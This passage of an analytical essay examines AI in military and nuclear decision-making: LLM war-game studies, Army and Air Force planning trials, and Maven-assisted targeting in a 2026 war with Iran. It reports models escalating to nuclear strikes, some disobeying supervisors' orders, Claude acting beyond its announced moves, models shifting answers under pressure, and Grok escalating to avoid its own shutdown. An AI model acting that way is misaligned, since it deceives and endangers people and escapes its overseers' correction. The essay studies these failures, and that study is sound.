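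Those votes do not prove that any of these governments wants an automatic launch system. The resolution covers whole command systems, including communications and early warning, and a government could object to that while still intending to leave the launch decision to a person. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation attacked a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", which is an objection to outside control of AI in general.

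Older agreements offered little help in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. In November, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the institute that Horowitz directs, concluded that governments find it easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

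Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding ban on automated launch, which signatories would also write into their domestic law. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible, but think states would face greater consequences for breaking a formal promise. They also want NATO to practise responding to an automated threat in war games, and advise its members never to build such a system.

The United States and China continued their talks in September 2026, when their presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,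 Bessent says* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The nine states boycotted the UN conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

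## How language models decide in war games

A government that promises to keep its nuclear weapons under human control can still let officials ask a language model for advice. Whether officials should trust that advice depends partly on what models recommend as a crisis gets worse. Researchers have tested this in war games where models either lead countries or advise their leaders.

### Putting a model in charge of a country

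Most of these tests work roughly as follows:

1. A prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions, describes the country it leads or advises, the forces on each side and what is at stake.
2. The model reads a menu of actions, which might run from surrender through sanctions and invasion to nuclear war.
3. It picks one, usually with a written explanation, while another model or a fixed script acts for the opponent.
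4. A program works out the consequences and adds them to the history that the models read before the next turn.
5. The researchers give each action an escalation score, which is higher for more violent or threatening actions, and compare the scores.

Some tests stop after a single decision.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, reports an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations. All five escalated, although peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. Some models got into arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear attacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 later models. Some of these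 models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave human national security experts and language models the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the study's more cautious statement that models' responses "can be more aggressive". Both report that changes to the scenario strongly affected what the models did.

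### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In 2021, Payne thought machines would be limited as strategists. For the 2026 study, he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

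The menu had 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne showed the models descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that moved nuclear weapons towards the front (175) therefore gained territory from one that launched a full-scale conventional assault (80). Each nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an "accident" that raised it by one to three steps.

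| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% (accidents) | 7% |
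| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |

The result that made headlines was that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which is easy to misread. The figure means that at least one side reached that level at some point in 20 of the 21 games. (The exception was the game in which GPT-5.2 played itself.)

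A much smaller share of individual choices reached that level. Payne counts 28, excluding those made on the last turn of each game. Even if both players had also reached it on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 choices, or 11 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure also seems to include some threats. Payne counts a score of 450 or more as tactical use, and a threat to destroy the enemy's cities scores 850 even if nobody has fired anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If neither side used one later in those games, the number of games with actual nuclear use would be as low as 17.

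Even 17 of 21 is a lot, and it is just as worrying that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. If models behaved this way when drafting options for the president in the blockade, her list might include several levels of force but no concessions.

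#### Deadlines

In nine games, the models knew only that play could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its five games without a deadline and all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split this lopsided less than 1% of the time. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

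The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. One prompt warned that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another said that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first scenario in earlier rounds, when the deadline was not enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

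These deadlines limited the number of moves rather than the time to think, so the closest real parallel is a leader facing final defeat, not one who must decide by morning. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without deadlines could have judged the model cautious and discovered its mistake only while losing a war.

#### Deception and forecasting

Payne also compared what the models announced with what they did. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more extreme actions went further than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it later.

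Claude misled its opponents at times. In one game, it announced that it would deploy nuclear weapons and instead threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. But the figures probably exaggerate how much its honesty changed. Payne counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the announcement. Most conventional actions are about 10 points apart, so Claude could go several steps beyond its announcement and still match it. Most nuclear actions are 75 to 150 points apart, so a single step usually counted as a mismatch. The evidence that Claude had a deliberate strategy is also weak. Payne quotes a passage in which he says Claude acknowledges the strategy, but Claude is explaining there why it went further than the move it expected from its opponent, not further than its own announcement.

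The models' forecasts of their opponents' moves are more relevant to a leader who wants advice. Claude's were within 50 points of the actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. In one game, Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike, just before GPT-5.2's attack ended the game.

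### One model, very different results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The team, from the Washington research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, half about crises that might escalate. They varied the country and the wording, then asked each of eight models for a recommendation five times per version, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

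Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of these answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies, which some models mentioned in their reasons, rather than bias.

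Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes the project as extending an earlier CSIS and Scale AI benchmark on foreign-policy decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that research on such decisions has also found that models differ widely and that a model's recommendations depend on which country it is advising.

The gap between 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because models have many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one strike.

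At the other extreme, Touchent tested a game in which launching always won. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt included the leaders' expectation that they would win, but no mention of civilians or ethics. Even when the country was certain to win without launching, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 40 per cent of the time.

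GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advised a real country on one decision | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Led an invented country | 1 of 5 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Led an invented country | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Advised an invented country that could win without launching | 30 of 30 runs |

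The rows count different things, but the results differ by more than that can explain. A government could not tell from any one of these results whether GPT-5.2 would give cautious advice.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model launches. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero when Touchent used a Japanese version of the prompt. With the English prompt, it rose to 93 per cent when he added an instruction to reason and write the analysis in English. Some models were far steadier, though not necessarily safer. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run in all four languages that Touchent tried.

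### Newer models and the reasons they give

Fitoussi (2026), in the personal blog post *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested several models newer than those in these studies. In one test, the model led a country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The model could prevent this only by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It attacked 10 times out of 12 when it led the United States against China, but never when it led China against the United States. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern.

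Sonnet defended both choices with moral arguments and never gave nationality as a reason. As the United States, it argued that the attack was proportionate because it would kill no more people than it saved. As China, it argued that the attack was hard to justify because it would kill as many people as it saved. A president would have seen only one of these arguments, and either could have persuaded her. Someone would have had to swap the countries and ask again to notice the inconsistency.

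Fitoussi also tested whether models would put their own survival first. All five models chose to de-escalate a minor naval incident when the alternative carried a 10 per cent risk of war. Fitoussi then added to the scenario that parliament would permanently shut the model down if it de-escalated again. Four models still de-escalated almost every time, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs. This was one artificial scenario, but officials could easily run similar checks on a model before using it for advice.

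### Whether the games invite escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and several of the prompts warned against looking weak. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. Two simulated nuclear powers in a border dispute avoided war, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

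League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) offers more evidence that prompts matter. In 3,604 simulated games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, prompt wording that emphasised coercion increased escalation in all eight models.

Another explanation is that models learn from writing that covers threats and deterrence much more than compromise. According to League and Dawson, Panda and Reddie (2026) make this argument in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. The two explanations are compatible, since a goal could lead a model to draw on what it has learned about coercion.

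If explicit goals do cause escalation, that is not very reassuring, because real leaders have goals too. The president would probably tell her advisers that she wants the blockade lifted, and she might need to state just as clearly what she would give up to avoid a war.

The list of options may matter less when a model makes only one decision. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, they mostly combined the existing options or attached conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure.

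### Whether models treat a game as a game

Launching nuclear weapons in a board game doesn't show that a player is willing to kill anyone, and the same may be true of a model. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Models showed restraint when Jensen and colleagues asked about real countries, which also suggests that games exaggerate how readily models would recommend nuclear use.

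Military planning involves many hypothetical questions. An officer might ask a model to plan for a war that may never happen, and the answer could end up in a real plan. If the model treats the question as a game, the officer may not notice.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games run by language models should not inform military plans or crisis decisions without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that others can check. Matlin would use the games to find weaknesses in models that might influence decisions. This is sensible because a game can reveal a dangerous weakness even if it cannot show how often that weakness would appear in a real crisis.

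### Whether people would do better

Human players also start nuclear wars in games. The 1983 American war game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). In Burga's experiment, about 9 per cent of people struck first even without a machine's advice.

Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with that of real leaders, none of whom has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. That compares models in a game with people in real crises, who had their own lives and countries to lose. A fairer test would have people play Payne's game under the same rules. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people this way, so their results cannot show that models are more dangerous than human advisers. Lamparth and colleagues directly compared models with people, but they used older models and included no nuclear options.

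RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports some agreement between models and people. In the author's AI-run games, nuclear use was most plausible when a country's situation was critical but its existence was not at stake. The author had already reached the same conclusion from tabletop exercises and political-military analysis. When the models used nuclear weapons, the strikes were usually limited and rarely brought a decisive victory. This agreement does not prove that either models or people are right, because models learn from what people have written about nuclear war.

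### Whether leaders would ask

The AI Frontiers article argues that none of this matters much for nuclear launch decisions, because leaders would neither hand those decisions to a machine nor consult one about them. Leaders trust their own judgement, and authoritarian ones are especially reluctant to share power. In a democracy, proposing to let AI decide would end a career. Armed forces also don't need AI to aim nuclear weapons at large targets that they chose long ago. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

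These are good reasons to expect that few leaders would give up the launch decision, although a government losing a war might still be tempted. They are weaker reasons to think that leaders would never ask for advice. The article says leaders would not "blindly follow" a machine, but people often consult advisers they do not obey. It also notes that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time, but an adviser can be influential without that much trust. The cadets' robot adviser was persuasive even though several of them distrusted its morals.

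A leader who never uses a chatbot still depends on people who might. An analyst could ask a model to summarise intelligence about the blockade, and a planner could ask for options. By the time a general presents three of them to the president, nobody in the room may know which ideas came from software. Junior staff can have great influence this way, as Petrov did through what he reported to his superiors.

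The AI Frontiers article accepts that AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war. It warns that AI-generated images have already misled heads of state, and that weapons guided with the help of AI could leave leaders only minutes to respond to an attack. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and reinforce their blind spots. The AI Frontiers article therefore gives stronger reasons to doubt that a machine will launch the missiles than to dismiss concerns about the information officials get from models.

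In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a milder action in others. Two planners who each ask the same model the same question once could therefore get different answers, and only one of them might include a nuclear threat among the president's options.

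## Command staffs using AI in trials and in war

Since 2025, American officers have used AI to draft plans in exercises and to choose targets in a war. Unlike most people in the laboratory experiments, these officers know the work and do it in teams. But a staff rarely plans the same operation both with and without AI, so observers can seldom tell what difference AI made.

### Planning with a theatre army

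In late May 2025, the US Army War College tried out Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI, in a week-long war game with staff officers from US Northern Command, which defends North America. The officers worked at the operational level, on the plans of a theatre army, the headquarters that manages land forces across a whole region. The U.S. Army War College's *Issue Papers* describes it as the first classified game about war plans at that level. Scale AI also helped to test models on nuclear policy.

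*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports three faults in Donovan. It could not calculate, so its answers were guesses when officers asked how long a unit would take to move. It also reasoned poorly about geography, which made its timetables for moving units even less reliable. Finally, it lost track of earlier rounds of planning unless the officers managed its memory. The programme that funded Donovan paid for licences but not for further development, and the faults remained.

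The college's own war gamers made these judgements. Wilcox and Pfaff give no scores and do not compare the staff with one that planned without Donovan, so their account is good evidence that the faults existed but does not show whether the plans were better or worse overall. They conclude that current generative AI is ill-suited to improving senior leaders' thinking at the strategic level, but one operational game cannot support so broad a claim.

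*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025 in which a team on a course for theatre-army staff planned operations in the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan, an AI tool. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked it for a plan, which looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, yet one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the episode.

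That remark is a clear case of automation bias, because the team had already found the flaw. The half-hour before it is harder to interpret, because teams also get stuck on a colleague's first idea, and Wilcox and Metcalf had no comparison team that started from a person's flawed draft.

An exercise on 1 July came closer to a strategic decision. Officers training as army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it. The lead facilitator noticed that neither the officers nor Donovan had considered Taiwan.

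The omission is weak evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that language models cannot reason about problems without precedent. The public writing about China used to train models includes a great deal about Taiwan, and the students, who presumably can reason about such problems, missed it too. The exercise is evidence against the hope that software will catch what a like-minded group overlooks. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal.

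### The Air Force's timed trials

The US Air Force published more numbers from its 2025 experiments in Las Vegas, a series of short trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants included battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the second and third sprints, six industry teams and one Air Force team built software to help the battle managers.

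For the second sprint, the table combines the official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), with a general's remarks to reporters, as reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The figures for the third sprint come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article.

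| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Plan a sequence of actions, such as a bomber's route and the aircraft that support it |
| Time with software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality | Software about as accurate as people | 97% of plans viable for the best software, 48% for people |
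| Known errors | Some plans unworkable, such as a heat-seeking weapon in cloudy weather | Organisers saw no invented or irrelevant output |

The difference in speed is too large to be a fluke. The number of plans is less helpful than it sounds. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them, three times as long as a crew took to work out its own. (Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a smaller figure, ten options from the software against three from people.)

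The quality figures make the software look better than it is, because they compare the best program with typical human performance. DASH 3's simulation also could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A program that failed to account for clouds in DASH 2 might therefore have had less chance to repeat the mistake in DASH 3.

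Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the crews in DASH 2, but the officers who announced the results also led the programme. The public accounts do not explain how anyone decided that a plan was viable. General Claude's comments were more cautious than the press releases. He said that a human would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

Henley reports that operators began DASH 3 sceptical and came to trust the software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of its plans "about 80% solutions" and a good basis for further work. Her trust is well calibrated if she can find what those plans lack or get wrong. The Air Force has not published how often operators caught a bad plan, which would be more informative than whether they liked the tool. The War College team also started from a machine's draft, and took half an hour to see what was wrong with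 it.

Small Wars Journal (2026) also gives a favourable account of a November 2025 war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College. It reports that AI sped up the work and helped inexperienced planners apply military doctrine more deeply. The college's faculty have led the Army's effort to bring AI into military education, so they were not neutral judges.

### Limits that newer models may have overtaken

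In the July games, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Current models can write and run a short program to calculate a movement time instead of guessing it. The specialised software in DASH 3 already accounted for fuel, timing and routes. The complaints about arithmetic and geography are therefore probably out of date, although a staff on a classified network may have to use an older model than the public does.

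The War College has since examined newer models itself. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton first held a mock version of the college's final oral examination on 3 February 2026, as they describe in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (2026). The strategic questions included how the United States could keep hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), three faculty panels gave Anthropic's Claude an average of 3.98, an A, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all earned about a B+. A speaker on the college's podcast, War Room, recalled that Wheaton had called AI a mediocre staff officer about two years earlier. The speaker argued that it was now a good one that still makes mistakes.

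The examiners also found that the models' answers got worse over a long conversation and tended to change under pressure. The second fault matters more for strategy because supporters of machine advice hope software will tell leaders what loyal advisers will not, and a model cannot do this if it changes its answer when a general objects.

Better models may not reduce the deference that Wilcox and Metcalf saw, and could increase it, since people check a machine less when it is nearly always right. Examining a model's answers does not measure how a tired staff uses them.

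### From 50,000 users to 1.5 million

In September 2025, The War Zone reported a Pentagon official's estimate that fewer than 50,000 of the department's 3 million people used AI in their work. That December, the Pentagon was promoting GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the site gained 1.5 million users in six months.

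The two counts may not measure the same thing, but trust is unlikely to have grown thirtyfold in nine months. Access and encouragement from leadership did change. Nichols describes a Pentagon poster in the style of Uncle Sam that reads "I want YOU to use AI". A count of users includes people who logged in once because a superior expected it. It would also include the war-college officers who supported one kind of AI more than they trusted it.

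People also trust the same technology for some jobs and not others. Wilcox and Pfaff warned in December 2025 that suppliers oversell generative AI. According to a note under their article, Google's Gemini wrote the abstract through the department's new AI website, "with light editing from an author".

Refusing to use an AI system is often better evidence about trust than using it. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him. A staff officer may not be able to do the same if the whole headquarters uses one system for planning.

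### Choosing targets in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military soon confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported. Much of this work ran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

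Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Staffs therefore used the software widely, but the figure does not show how much they delegated to it, because "supported" could mean recommending a target or only displaying it on a map.

Accounts of Claude's role also differ. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven, running Claude, helped to generate and rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. This distinction may matter little to an officer in a hurry.

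All of these accounts concern which targets to hit in a war that political leaders had already chosen to fight. Targeting can still have strategic effects. Summers explains that in British practice a legal adviser asks whether the armed forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks whether they should. A lawful strike might split an alliance or anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. If software shortens the process to minutes, staffs will find the policy adviser's question the hardest to answer in time.

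### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Just Security reports that the school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

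Evidence that the United States fired the missiles comes from officials who spoke to reporters. In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), two sources confirmed that the inquiry pointed to an American strike. But the military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

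What AI contributed is a matter of conflicting reports:

- In March, sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people working from old information had made the mistake. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason for doubt.
- In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review blamed flawed intelligence, old images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this under a headline that drops the other causes.
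- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes unconnected databases and a note, which the military missed, identifying the site as a school.
- In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes presents this as his belief, not as a finding.

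These reports conflict less than the headlines suggest, because it is people who rely on the software. If Maven took the site from an outdated list, a person using the same list could have picked it too. If the reviewers never saw the note about the school, this was not automation bias in the strict sense, which means following a machine despite contrary evidence. The more serious possibility is that the Pentagon let software replace hours of work during which an analyst might have found the note.

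A decision about the war's aims may also have contributed. The New York Times reported that President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, while American military intelligence had focused on Iran's missiles and on other countries. Staffs may therefore have been choosing quickly among the sites analysts had checked least.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that it ended a programme for protecting civilians in 2025. US Central Command, which ran the war, cut its own team for this work from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Without the full inquiry report, outsiders cannot tell how much of the blame belongs to those cuts and how much to the software. Members of Congress demanded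 the inquiry's findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI, this time to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reported. In Tao Burga's nuclear experiment, by contrast, people who had seen a machine fail once were much less likely to follow it. An armed force that has built its planning around a system cannot drop it so easily. Using more AI could still be sensible, since a program that compares each target with a public map might have flagged a school.

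Despite years of use, Maven has not yet been shown to protect civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after it was introduced, with no evidence that the software reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that Maven caused the rise, because how the United States fought there could also have changed.

### Checking targets at machine speed

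On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was a good guide to the critics' concerns but could not establish how long American officers spend on each target.

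A rough calculation suggests that militaries can partly choose how quickly they check targets. If each of the 13,500 strikes had its own target and each check took an hour, 100 analysts could have done the work in 135 hours each, or a little over three working weeks. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour, but buildings such as schools stay in place. Many military targets are buildings, and a staff can check them long before a war. So a government can check fixed targets carefully if it employs enough analysts and starts early.

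The checks must also be able to catch errors. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts need to know when to question a machine's recommendation. A second person who looks at the same outdated record will usually approve it again. A reviewer at Minab needed a recent photograph, or at least a warning about how old the information was.

### What would make airmen trust agents

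The Air Force wants to go beyond software that makes recommendations and use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Doctrine sets out how a force fights, including where agents fit in, and training teaches people what agents do well. Only permissions turn advice into delegation, because they determine what an agent may do without human approval.

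Agents need more trust than advisers because their mistakes can add up before anyone sees them. If an agent gets each step of a task right 97 per cent of the time, the score of the best software in DASH 3, and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time. Wilcox and Metcalf make a similar objection to agents, arguing that a model that fails at one planning task would be performing a chain of them.

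Nichols, who runs a group of agents at home as a hobby, is more optimistic and wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates who must qualify for each kind of mission. He warns that their abilities are uneven, so an airman who has watched an agent do something difficult cannot assume it will manage something easy. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved.

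Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners make models fail in training before using them in operations. That fits Burga's result, and it would help airmen learn where an agent is weak. Training designed only to make airmen comfortable with an agent could raise their trust in it whether or not it is reliable, and the Air Force could mistake that increase for success.

### Who sets the limits

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who decides what a military may delegate to a model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it considered models too unreliable to control them. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and held that a supplier should not set policy for the armed forces. The dispute was unresolved in mid-March, when Claude was closely integrated into Pentagon systems, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside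 Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*.

Anthropic had the better case on reliability, and the Pentagon had the better case on authority. Anthropic knows more than a general does about when its model fails, but voters did not choose it to decide how their country fights. A limit in one company's contract also binds only that company's model, and the Pentagon can buy another. A law would cover every supplier, and voters can remove the legislators who write it.

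Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* linked this dispute to the Minab strike. But if a person approved that strike, as Petraeus believes, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. Such a ban also would not stop a president from asking Claude whether to start a war.
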